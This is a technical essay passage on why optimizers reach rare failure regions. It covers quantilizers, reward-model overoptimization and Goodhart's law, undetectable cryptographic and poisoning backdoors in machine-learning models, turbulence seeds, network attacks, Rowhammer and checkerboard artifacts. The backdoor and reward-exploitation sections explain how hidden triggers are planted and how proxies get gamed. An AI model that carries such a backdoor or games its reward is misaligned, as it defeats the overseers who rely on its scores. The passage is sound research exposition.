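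A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If we knew only an optimizer's divergence, and it was 4.6 nats, the bound in the previous section would allow it to land in the region 38% of the time. The quantilizer has a much stronger guarantee because it can raise *each* outcome's probability at most a hundredfold, while a KL limit applies only to an average. Best-of-100 has the same cap, and therefore the same guarantee.

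The guarantee has several limits:

- It is relative to the reference distribution. If ordinary actions are already dangerous, the quantilizer may be up to 100 times as dangerous.
- It covers one decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one is 63%.
- It weakens quickly if the system applies it step by step. Quantilizing three successive choices at q = 0.01 can multiply the probability of a whole plan by a million, which leaves no protection against a plan that was one in a million.
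- It costs performance. The quantilizer does only as well as the average of the top 1%, so anyone who wants better results has a reason to lower q. At q = one in a million, the bound on the chance of disaster reaches 100%.

A quantilizer is therefore most useful where fairly common actions already do much better than the typical one. Harmful outcomes that are rare under the reference distribution stay rare under an optimizer that limits how much more likely any outcome can become. The theorem does not cover optimizers without such a limit.

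### Feedback

A hypothetical lock has 100 switches and opens at only one setting. A random setting is right about once in 10³⁰ tries, and someone who learns only whether the lock has opened can do little better than guess. If a display shows how many switches are correct, anyone can open the lock with about a hundred flips, by changing one switch at a time and changing it back if the number falls. The display changes only the feedback. The region that opens the lock has the same probability in both cases, and always landing in it still takes 69 nats.

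A score can guide a search as the display does. Suppose an exploit requires six habits, and a learner shows each one independently one time in ten, so all six occur together one time in a million. If each habit raises the score by itself, the learner can pick them up one after another in about ten tries each, or about 60 in all. If the score rises only when all six occur together, the learner needs about a million tries.

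Gradients provide feedback on every part of the input at once, which is why the attacks on ResNet50 needed so few runs of the network. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a gradient-guided method to search for texts of 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would get a high score from Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model. After 1,000 iterations and about eight hours, their best text was one that the language model Llama 2-chat would write about once in 10⁵⁸² tries. Nobody would have obtained this text by sampling from Llama, although the number exaggerates how rare high-scoring texts are as a group, because any particular text of that length is improbable.

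The text scored only modestly above Llama's average. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. The same divergence would allow a policy to pick the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers. An optimizer penalized for divergence would therefore have no reason to use the text, however easy it was to find.

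Feedback can also lead away from a region. If each correct switch lowered the number on the display, someone trying to raise the number would end with every switch wrong. A general-purpose optimizer's only feedback is the proxy score, which can guide it to an exploit if near misses score better than ordinary behavior. A targeted search can instead measure how close the system is to failing and use that as feedback.

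### Failures that no efficient search can find

Cryptography provides an extreme case of a search with no feedback on how close a guess is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the program. Anyone with the company's secret key can then get any loan approved by changing a few minor digits of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

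Their first construction uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The company treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. It adds a signature check alongside the ordinary classifier. If the signature is valid, the check sets the answer instead of the classifier. To use the backdoor, the company signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part.

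Every application therefore has a failure close to it, but valid signatures are so sparse that random testing will practically never produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient targeted search without the secret key can find a single input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, even if it can read the whole program. The program contains only the public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help the search make new ones either.

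An inspector who reads the code in this construction may notice the signature check, but a second construction hides the backdoor even from that inspector. The company tampers only with the random first-layer weights of a simple network. The tampered weights look like ordinary Gaussian draws but contain a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every feature and therefore the label. Distinguishing these weights from untampered ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. If training without tampering would have produced a classifier with no nearby failures, no efficient search can find one in the tampered classifier, because finding one would expose the tampering. However, this backdoor is easier to copy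 than the first, because anyone who sees an altered input next to its original can subtract the two and recover the key.

These results are a problem for both arguments, because neither a search aimed at failure nor a search for high scores finds these failures. Even if the company gave its backdoor the highest score in the system, an optimizer that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would miss it.

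Such failures probably don't arise by accident. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples can't make it misbehave whenever an input satisfies a secret rule, if that rule is too hard for a defender to learn. If the attack succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

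Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographic key. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their attacker controls the program or its random numbers.

Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the proof does not cover how hard it is to find the first one. A weakness left by ordinary training could still be hard to find by chance, but there is no general reason to expect it to have the protection of a cryptographic key.

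#### Whether the cryptography still holds

The signature construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. Several results from late 2026 are relevant to this question.

In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. One-way functions require only that no *polynomial-time* algorithm can reverse them, and the paper doesn't provide one. But the result weakens the case for any scheme whose security estimates assumed exponential hardness.

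On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods and say that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. If someone breaks one signature scheme, backdoors built on it lose their protection, but a dishonest trainer can switch to another, since any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme.

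The lattice assumption behind the second construction had a scare in August, when a researcher published a supposedly fast quantum attack. The paper turned out to have critical errors, as fprox notes in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* In November, Anthropic reported a real quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without that structure, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. Some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for the unstructured kind, and that is the kind on which Goldwasser and colleagues rely. (They also give a variant for ReLU networks, which depends on a separate assumption about finding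 hidden clusters in random graphs. The November findings don't address it.)

So both main constructions still stand in early December 2026, but they rest on unproved assumptions. The weaknesses that the two companies found had always been in the mathematics. Decades of searching without finding a failure are weaker evidence than a proof, especially when much stronger searchers arrive.

### When the score pays for the region

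Even when an optimizer can reach a region, it will move there only if its objective favors doing so. This condition can be stated precisely for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Training maximizes the score from a reward model, minus β points for each nat of divergence from the starting model. As Beirami and colleagues explain, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β).

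Suppose answers in a region of probability p all score Δ points more than every other answer. The region then takes up more than half of the best policy's output once

Δ > β ln(1/p).

For a region with probability one in a million, the threshold score advantage is 13.8β. For one in a trillion, it is 27.6β, so doubling the advantage makes up for the region being a million times rarer. If a region has no advantage, its probability doesn't rise. These results describe the ideal policy, which actual training may never reach if the policy never samples the region.

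#### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selecting for it also selects for the difference between them. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly.
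- *Extremal*: optimization pushes into a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. Children who read well may borrow more library books, but making every child borrow ten books needn't improve their reading.
- *Adversarial*: someone else games the proxy.

Only adversarial failures need a person or program that deliberately exploits the proxy, which supports the argument from selection. But the kinds of failure differ a lot in severity. Regressional failure is often mild, and *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, since one can correct for the expected error. Extremal failure involves rare regions most directly. People have had little chance to check the proxy in a range that almost never occurs under the reference distribution, and behavior there can change sharply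 with little warning.

#### Heavy-tailed error

Whether more optimization produces real improvement or error depends largely on how often very large errors occur. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, which is roughly true of wealth but not of human height.

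Suppose someone wants tall people but ranks everyone by height in centimeters plus wealth in thousands of dollars. The people at the top will be extremely rich and of about average height. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for scores that add an independent error X to the true value V. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the required score rises, the average true value of whatever passes falls back to what it was without any selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If X has sufficiently light tails and V has no upper limit, that average grows without bound as the required score rises.

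*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

Heavy tails also let a policy raise its average reward substantially despite a limit on KL divergence. If a reward's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion draws. A policy that gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of draws raises the average by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that gets more than a million points once in 100,000 draws also raises the average by about 15 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With a normally distributed reward, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average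 by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

This is consistent with the bound on P(region). The policy visits the region rarely, but the rewards there are so large that they dominate the average. The same is true of costs, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small expected harm if harms are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer's guarantee still holds if the expected cost under the reference distribution is finite, because no outcome can become more than 1/q times as likely.

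Kwa and colleagues then checked two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Light tails in the total score suggest, but don't prove, that the errors also have light tails.

That would be reassuring if errors were independent of true value, but they probably aren't. Other researchers have found that true quality falls when training pushes hard enough against small reward models, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the difference. One of their examples shows how little of it is necessary. Let true value follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard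 deviation of 2 (taking the 4 in their notation as a variance), and all other answers get none. The score is unbiased at every level of true value, and all the tails are light. But an answer that really deserves a score above 10 comes up less than once in 10²³ draws, while a mediocre answer gets one by error about four times in ten million. Practically everything that scores above 10 is therefore worth less than 1. (The paper gives the limit of the average true value as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least help from error.)

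A bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed case, though it can create other errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, capping a stock-trading agent's rewards leaves it with no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Which premises hold as theorems

The argument from rarity claims that very rare outcomes turn up only when someone looks for them. This is provably true of an optimizer that makes no outcome more than k times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, because its chance of reaching a region of probability p is then at most kp. Best-of-n selection meets this condition with k = n, and a q-quantilizer meets it with k = 1/q. The bound holds whatever the optimizer's goal is. Without such a cap, the claim can fail badly, because a score that gives partial credit can lead an optimizer to the rare region in a few steps. An ordinary goal does not by itself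 prevent this.

The argument from selection assumes that a search for high scores ends where scores are high. This is a theorem for unlimited sampling, and for the ideal policy under a small enough divergence penalty. If one-way functions exist, it is false in general for searches that have to finish in a reasonable time. The argument also assumes that some failures score high, which depends on the proxy. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, such failures can exist but do little damage, because selection raises the true value too. If the errors are heavy-tailed, or concentrated among mediocre outcomes, stronger selection increasingly favors outcomes whose scores are inflated by error.

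## Physical systems: pipe flow, networks and memory chips

Pipes, communication networks and memory chips can all withstand large random disturbances but fail under smaller ones with a particular shape. Most of these systems are never attacked, so how much this weakness matters depends on whether the disturbances they meet in ordinary use are more like random noise or more like the worst case. People have measured this for some physical systems.

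### Why laminar flow needs a push

At low speed, water in a straight pipe moves in smooth layers that slide past one another. Engineers call this laminar flow. Faster flow can become turbulent and full of eddies, and pumping it then takes much more power. The Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, increases with the mean speed U and the pipe's diameter D, and decreases with the fluid's viscosity ν.

Pipe flow apparently has no critical Reynolds number above which even the slightest disturbance keeps growing, though many other flows do. Marensi, Willis and Kerswell write in *Stabilisation and drag reduction of pipe flows by flattening the base profile* (2018) that all the theoretical and numerical evidence indicates that an infinitesimal disturbance eventually dies out. Turbulence therefore needs a disturbance of some definite size, and the Reynolds number at which it appears depends on how well the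 experiment limits disturbances. In 1883, Osborne Reynolds saw turbulence begin at about 2,000 in one set of experiments and at about 13,000 in another, where he had minimized disturbances. In 1961, Pfenninger reached 100,000 before turbulence began, in a very tightly controlled experiment.

A disturbance in pipe flow can grow a great deal before it dies out. Fluid near the wall moves slowly and fluid in the middle moves fast, so a weak rolling motion that swaps the two creates long streaks of fast and slow fluid with much more energy than the roll. Viscosity then wears down the roll, and the streaks fade. But if the disturbance has grown large enough by then, it can sustain itself, and the flow becomes turbulent.

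### The minimal seed

Laminar flow's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the flow becomes laminar again. The boundary of this basin, called the edge, plays the same role as a classifier's decision boundary. The minimal seed is the point on the edge closest to laminar flow, measured by the disturbance's kinetic energy. It is effectively the lowest-energy disturbance of any shape that triggers turbulence, though strictly it lies on the edge and only a slightly stronger disturbance would trigger it. Energy is proportional to the square of velocity, so a thousandfold gap in energy is about a 32-fold gap in velocity.

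For image classifiers, one gradient computed at the original picture was usually enough to find a failure. That doesn't work here, because the edge lies a finite distance away and the behavior of tiny disturbances is a poor guide to it. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (Kerswell, Pringle and Willis, 2014) illustrates this with a two-variable system whose stable state is at (0, 0) and whose basin ends at the horizontal line X₂ = 1. The nearest point on that line is straight up, at 90 degrees. The tiny disturbance that grows most points at 48 degrees, and a step in that direction has to be 35% longer to reach the line. Real flows can be similar. In *Minimal seeds in the Stokes boundary layer*, Eaves (2026) studied an oscillating flow over a flat plate and found that only 77% of the minimal seed's energy was in the pattern that a linear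 analysis would pick.

The search for a minimal seed therefore has to follow the whole evolution of the flow:

1. Fix a starting energy E₀ and a time T, and guess a disturbance with that energy.
2. Simulate the flow forward to time T and record how much energy the disturbance then has.
3. Run a related set of equations, the adjoint equations, backward from T to the start. This gives the gradient of the final energy with respect to every detail of the starting disturbance. (Programs that train neural networks compute gradients in much the same way.)
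4. Change the disturbance a little in the direction of the gradient, rescale it to energy E₀, and repeat from step 2 until the final energy stops rising.
5. Increase E₀ slightly and start again.

At low E₀, the search finds a disturbance that grows and then fades. At some higher E₀, the highest final energy it finds jumps, because the disturbance now triggers turbulence, which has much more energy than any fading disturbance. The first disturbance to produce this jump is the estimate of the minimal seed. Researchers have used this method successfully on simulated flows with between a hundred thousand and a million variables.

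A search of this kind can stop at a local maximum. Pringle, Willis and Kerswell (2015), in *Fully localised nonlinear energy growth optimals in pipe flow*, ran the search from 13 different guesses in a pipe about 25 diameters long, and every run ended at one of two disturbances. The better one had 99% of its energy within a stretch of seven diameters.

This search maximizes energy growth, and its objective does not include turbulence. *Minimal seeds for shear flow turbulence* (2011) still reports that once the energy is high enough, the search "naturally seeks out" disturbances that cause turbulence. This fits the argument from selection, but the researchers chose an objective on which turbulence scores high because they wanted to find it. A search for low pumping costs would avoid the same disturbances, since turbulence increases drag.

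### How much less energy the seed needs

Marensi and colleagues measured the gap in simulations of a pipe five diameters long, at Reynolds numbers of 2,400, 3,500, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. At each Reynolds number, they generated 10 to 12 random velocity fields by scattering energy over a fixed set of wavelengths, then raised the energy of each field until turbulence began and lasted. They repeated this with random fields confined to a fifth of the pipe's length and a third of the way around it, and with snapshots of turbulent flow.

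The minimal seed needed almost three orders of magnitude less energy than the random noise that filled the pipe. Confining the noise to a small region narrowed that gap by almost one order of magnitude. At Re = 2,400, the seed's energy was less than a hundred-thousandth of the laminar flow's energy in the same stretch of pipe.

The thresholds fall as the flow speeds up, roughly as Re^(−γ), with a different exponent γ for each kind of disturbance. Marensi and colleagues fitted γ to the four higher Reynolds numbers and compared it with earlier laboratory results:

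| Disturbance | Exponent γ | Fall in threshold energy when Re doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Small jets (laboratory) | 2 | 4-fold |
| Snapshots of turbulence | 2.02 | 4.1-fold |
| Random, filling the pipe | 2.19 | 4.6-fold |
| Random, localized | 2.38 | 5.2-fold |
| Paired blowing and suction (laboratory) | 2.8 | 7.0-fold |
| Minimal seed | 2.83 | 7.1-fold |

The gap of three orders of magnitude is close to what a flat boundary would produce. Under the √d law for flat boundaries, a random disturbance needs about d times as much energy as the worst one to cross the boundary. Each random field used at least 540 complex amplitudes, or more than 1,000 real numbers, and the measured energy ratio was almost 1,000. But the team used the same set of wavelengths at every Reynolds number, so counting dimensions would predict a constant gap. The fitted exponents instead imply that the gap between the seed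 and pipe-filling noise doubles each time the Reynolds number triples. This is partly because faster flow amplifies the seed more. In one stage of its growth, the seed's energy increased by a factor almost proportional to Re.

### A less exotic disturbance than it looks

Marensi and colleagues tested how precisely a disturbance must be shaped to trigger turbulence with a thousandth of the energy that noise needs. They repeated the whole search without the finer wavelengths. Keeping a quarter of the wavelengths along the pipe and a quarter of those around it, or about 6% of all combinations, hardly changed the threshold. (The paper describes this as retaining 25% of the modes, but its formula gives the smaller figure.) If the edge were flat and the surviving 6% were a random selection, the threshold would have risen about sixteenfold. The disturbance's effect must therefore come from its coarse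 structure, and an imperfect copy would also work. The threshold rose almost tenfold only when the search was limited to the first 3 × 2 modes. Disturbances limited to 2 × 1 modes apparently could not trigger turbulence at all.

The seed is also unusual only briefly. It begins as thin layers that lean against the flow. The flow tips them upright, which adds energy, and slanted waves then amplify the disturbance further. After the fluid has traveled about three diameters, the seed has roughly as much energy as localized noise that is just strong enough to cause turbulence. Marensi and colleagues therefore treat the seed at this stage as a good stand-in for typical disturbances. So the seed's advantage over localized noise is largely that the flow supplies its early growth.

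The scaling also depends on where the noise is placed. In *Finite Amplitude Scaling in Transitional Pipe Flows*, Vishnu and Chola (2025) put random velocities into roughly the outer quarter of the pipe. When the disturbed layer included the wall, the threshold velocity fell as about Re^(−1.5), so the threshold energy fell as about Re^(−3), slightly steeper than for the minimal seed. When the layer stopped 0.2% of the radius short of the wall, the velocity exponent was about −1.1. Disturbances that started at the wall also needed less energy. The evidence is thin, because they varied only the strength of their random patterns and did not run large samples, but it suggests that noise starting at the wall can share the seed's scaling without any search. The laboratory results in the table are consistent with this, since the crude method of blowing fluid in through one hole and sucking it out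 through another nearby gives almost the same exponent as the seed.

### When noise causes turbulence by itself

Random disturbances usually trigger turbulence once they are large enough. In *A probabilistic protocol for the assessment of transition and control*, Pershin, Beaume and Tobias (2019) simulated fluid between two plates sliding in opposite directions. They tested 200 random disturbances at each of 40 energy levels, at a Reynolds number of 500. Nearly all the weakest disturbances died out. At about a third of the energy of turbulence, 88% caused turbulence, and at the highest levels about 92% did. A single figure for "random-noise robustness" would hide this dependence on energy.

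The same experiments show that a change can help against noise without improving robustness in every respect. When the team made the walls oscillate sideways, the share of strong random disturbances that died out rose from about 8% to 29%, but there was no statistically detectable effect on weak ones. The energy of the edge state, a state on the basin's boundary, fell by 37%. Researchers often use this state as a measure of robustness, and a drop in its energy would ordinarily suggest a less robust flow. *Optimizing the control of transition to turbulence using a Bayesian method* (2021) notes that the minimal seed and the edge state are local features of the boundary and don't reveal its overall shape.

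Unlike a single kick, continuous weak noise can add up over time to a disturbance that makes the system escape its current state, though this happens rarely. Mathematicians call the most likely escape path, in the limit of very weak noise, an instanton. The probability of escape is roughly e^(−I/ε), where ε is the strength of the noise and I measures the total push required along that path. If this probability is one in a thousand, halving ε reduces it to about one in a million.

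*Connection between Nonlinear Energy Optimization and Instantons* (Lecoanet and Kerswell, 2018) showed that this path and the minimal seed are opposite limits of the same optimization problem. The minimal seed is the lowest-energy single push, and the instanton is the lowest-energy sequence of infinitely many pushes. In a model equation much simpler than pipe flow, a few optimized pushes already reproduced the instanton's main features. When weak noise does cause a failure, it therefore probably follows a path close to the one an optimizer would find, but only after a very long wait that the optimizer avoids.

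Recent simulations show something similar in pipe flow. Near its onset, turbulence exists in separate patches called puffs, and it survives only if puffs split in two faster than they die. Liu, Ni and Guan (2026), in *An Optimal Seed Reveals the Dynamical Route to Spontaneous Splitting*, used a simplified model to search for the smallest disturbance that makes a puff split. They then compared the optimized sequence of states with 11 spontaneous splits in full simulations at Re = 2,230. As the puffs split, they resembled the early, middle and late stages of the optimized sequence in order. The match with the last stage is weak evidence, because any split ends in two puffs, but the earlier matches are good evidence that spontaneous splits follow the same route as the optimized one.

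Liu and colleagues add that a spontaneous split need not pass through the optimal seed, because chaotic fluctuations can join the route from different starting states. This is a problem for the argument from rarity, which treats the probability of hitting one special disturbance as the probability of failure. Even if the seed is practically impossible to hit by chance, fluctuations can join its route from many other states. A fluctuation still needs a suitable structure as well as enough energy, so splitting remains a matter of chance.

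In practice, ordinary disturbances to pipes are more like strong noise than like the seed. Flow in oil and gas pipelines is generally turbulent without anyone having searched for a disturbance to trigger it. The worst case matters more to an experimenter trying to keep fast flow laminar, because the shape of the remaining disturbances becomes more important as they get weaker.

### Networks with hubs

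A network can also tolerate a lot of random damage and still be vulnerable to a well-chosen attack. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were placed at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, called scale-free, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so most nodes had only a few links and a few hubs had a great many.

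The team removed nodes either at random or in order from most links to fewest. They tracked the average number of steps between two nodes and the size of the largest connected piece. They did the same with a map of the internet (6,209 nodes) and a sample of the web (325,729 pages).

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the most connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | Falls apart at about 28% | Much the same |
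| Scale-free | Path length unchanged at 5%; falls apart only at about 75% | Path length doubles at 5%; falls apart at about 18% |
| Internet | Path length unchanged at 2.5% | Path length more than triples at 2.5%; falls apart at about 3% |
| Web sample | Large connected piece survives high rates of loss | Falls apart at about 6.7% |

The scale-free network has a gap because its nodes differ widely in how many links they have. Random removal mostly hits nodes with few links, which other nodes hardly depend on. The network with random links has almost no gap, because its nodes are nearly interchangeable.

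Anyone with the internet map can find the damaging set by sorting the nodes by number of links and taking the top 2.5%, which is 155 nodes. Random selection would pick exactly that set about once in 10³¹³ tries, though many similar sets would do nearly as much damage. Sorting requires no gradient or repeated trials, and it works because the number of links is visible in advance and is a good guide to the damage.

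*Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, a later paper, found the same pattern with a different measure, based on how efficiently nodes can reach each other. But the size of the gap is open to question, because counting removed nodes gives the loss of a hub the same weight as the loss of a node with two links. The distribution that Albert and colleagues give for the scale-free model implies that the most connected 5% of nodes have about 22% of all link ends, and the most connected 18% have about 42%. The scale-free network tolerates about four times as much random damage as targeted damage when damage is measured in nodes (75% against 18%), but less than twice as much when it is measured in link ends (75% against 42%).

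The internet result needs similar care. Each node on that map is an autonomous system, a whole network under one operator, rather than a single machine. Removing the top 3% means shutting down the 186 best-connected networks at once, which is a large disturbance. The simulations also leave out traffic, capacity and repairs. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, acknowledges that it considers only the pattern of connections, although robustness almost always involves dynamics. The results are sound as statements about graphs, but they don't establish how easily someone could bring down the internet.

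Albert and colleagues treat everyday router faults as random and put the router failure rate at 0.33%. If faults strike nodes regardless of how many links they have, ordinary activity resembles random noise and the hubs are nearly always safe. Hubs would be less safe if failures came from overload. Short routes tend to pass through hubs, so sending all traffic by the shortest route would put the most strain on the nodes whose loss does the most damage, even if nobody targeted them.

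### Memory chips

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors leak, so the hardware refreshes each row of them, typically every 64 milliseconds. The computer must activate a row before reading or writing it, and each activation slightly disturbs nearby rows. If a program activates the same row often enough between refreshes, bits in neighboring rows can flip. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

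The number of activations needed has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more densely. *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) puts the number at 139,000 for one type of memory in 2014, and at between 4,800 and 9,000 for a type used in low-power devices in 2020.

If a program spread its accesses evenly over a chip's many thousands of rows, no row would come near these figures. For years, the only programs known to reach them were written to do so, so this looked like a good example of a failure that only a targeted search would find.

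#### High access rates without an attacker

Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2022), in *MOESI-prime*, found the first exception. They connected a recording device to the memory of a server with two processors, of a kind that a major cloud provider uses, and ran ordinary benchmark programs. They then looked for the row with the most activations in any 64 milliseconds. The peak was 21,917 for memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, and 39,031 for terasort, which sorts large files. Some current memory can fail after as few as 20,000 activations by the counting method they used. (It counts activations on both sides of the disturbed row together. The figures from 2020 count one side, so 10,000 there corresponds to 20,000 here.)

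This happened because each of the two processors keeps its own copies of recently used data, and the server's rules for keeping these copies consistent caused many extra reads and writes to memory. When the team confined each program to one processor, the peaks fell to 6,349 and 8,369. They also wrote two test programs to provoke the effect, which reached 165,233 and more than 250,000 activations on the server's default settings. Sorting a file, with no search for a way to disturb memory, had reached about a sixth of the rate of the stronger test program.

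Loughlin and colleagues measured activation rates but did not report any flipped bits. Servers have protections that correct errors and refresh threatened rows early, and these would probably handle the one or two busy rows that a single benchmark produced. The team was concerned that many programs running at once might overwhelm those protections, particularly as thresholds continue to fall.

#### Flips in a simulator

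In *HammerSim*, Goswami, Akram and colleagues (2026) looked for bit flips in a simulated computer. They based the simulator's flip probabilities on experiments with real memory and ran ordinary programs from two standard collections of scientific and graph-processing benchmarks. They saw no flips at the default settings for a common type of memory.

They then made the simulated memory extremely fragile by setting the threshold to a single activation, making flips likely, and removing the caches that normally handle most memory accesses. Bits now flipped in all 13 programs. Three crashed, and the other ten finished with silent errors, although at least two of those ten still produced results that passed their checks. No real memory is anywhere near this fragile, so the experiment shows what would happen to programs if flips became common, but gives little evidence about when that might happen.

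The two papers seem to disagree about whether ordinary programs are dangerous because they measured different things. Ordinary programs also produced high access rates in HammerSim's own records of memory accesses, where rows passed a threshold of 45,000 activations about 20,000 times on average across the two collections. Exceeding the threshold usually has no effect, however. Goswami and colleagues estimated that the chance of a vulnerable cell flipping is between one in 50 billion and one in 500 million per activation. The programs also never produced the access pattern that disturbs neighboring rows most. Goswami and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that ordinary programs have flipped bits by accident, but their own runs at default settings add no evidence for it.

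Ordinary memory use therefore falls between noise and the worst case. Programs access the same data repeatedly, so their accesses are far more concentrated than random ones, but they aren't arranged as an attacker would arrange them. Uniform random access is a poor reference distribution for estimating the risk because it would make rates like terasort's look practically impossible.

The way these programs reached such rates doesn't quite match either of the opposing arguments. Nobody was looking for the failure, and no optimizer gained anything from it. Some of the extra memory traffic came from features designers had added to speed up servers, such as reading data before knowing whether it would be needed. Manufacturers lowered the threshold for failure by making memory denser. In pursuing ordinary goals, both groups reduced the margin between normal operation and failure, much as engineers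 who trim a structure's weight can leave it closer to buckling.

In this case, the cause could also be fixed. Loughlin and colleagues designed new data-sharing rules that skip the unnecessary reads and writes. In simulations of a two-processor server, these rules reduced the highest activation rates by an average of 77% across 23 ordinary programs, with almost no effect on speed.

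## Design optimizers with no adversary: structures, circuits and learned models

Engineers often give a program an ordinary goal, such as the stiffest bracket for a given weight, and let it search for a design. Such programs have ended up in exploit regimes for decades, even though nobody involved wants the design to fail. Sometimes the cause is an error in the model that the program uses to judge designs, which engineers can correct. In other cases the model is sound, but optimization makes the real object fragile, and understanding the object better does not make it less so.

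### Checkerboards

In topology optimization, a program computes where to put material in a given space. It divides the space into small squares and adjusts the density of each one between empty and solid. The usual goal is to make the structure as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material, by minimizing its compliance (roughly, how far the loads move it).

Without special precautions, such a program often fills parts of a design with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. A real sheet cut in this pattern would have almost no stiffness, because its solid squares would touch only at their corners. But the usual calculation makes the pattern look stiff, which engineers have known since 1995, according to *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation* (Rahmatalla and Swan, 2004). *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998)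 surveys ways to avoid the problem.

That calculation uses four-node finite elements, and it goes wrong as follows:

1. The program computes movements only at the four corners of each square, called nodes. It fills in the rest by interpolation, so every edge stays straight as the sheet deforms.
2. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node. In a real sheet, all the force between them would pass through a point, and the material there would deform enormously. Straight edges rule out this local deformation, so the shared node acts as a sound joint.
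3. A square's average sideways stretch is the mean of the stretch of its top and bottom edges. Each edge in a checkerboard borders one solid square and one empty one. The solid squares therefore stretch, on average, exactly as much as the whole sheet, and the empty squares can't take up more than their share.
4. The energy needed to stretch a solid square grows with the square of the stretch, so the total is lowest when all the solid squares stretch equally. Even then, the checkerboard needs half as much energy as a fully solid sheet, because half of it is solid. Its calculated stiffness is therefore half that of the solid sheet.

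The same reasoning applies to a vertical pull and to shear. Parallel solid strips can also provide half the stiffness of a full sheet along their length, but almost none across it. The calculation gives the checkerboard half the full sheet's stiffness in every direction at once, while a real sheet that is half empty and equally stiff in all directions can reach at most a quarter.

A rule meant to produce clear designs also encourages the checkerboard pattern. Manufacturers usually want each square to be either solid or empty, so programs penalize densities in between. Rahmatalla and Swan make stiffness proportional to the fourth power of density. A region of uniform half-density then has 1/16 of full stiffness, while a checkerboard with the same amount of material has 1/2, eight times as much. Wherever a design would benefit from about half the possible material, maximizing stiffness therefore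 strongly favors the checkerboard.

Finite elements of this type restrict how a structure can deform, so they can overestimate its stiffness but never underestimate it. A search for stiff designs therefore favors those with the largest errors, whereas a search for flexible designs would avoid them.

A random layout would hardly ever show the problem. If a coin toss made each square solid or empty in a mesh of 60 by 10 squares, the coarsest that Rahmatalla and Swan tested, a perfect six-by-six checkerboard patch would appear somewhere in about one layout in 125 million. The optimizer calculates how a small change in each square's density would affect the compliance, so it doesn't depend on chance.

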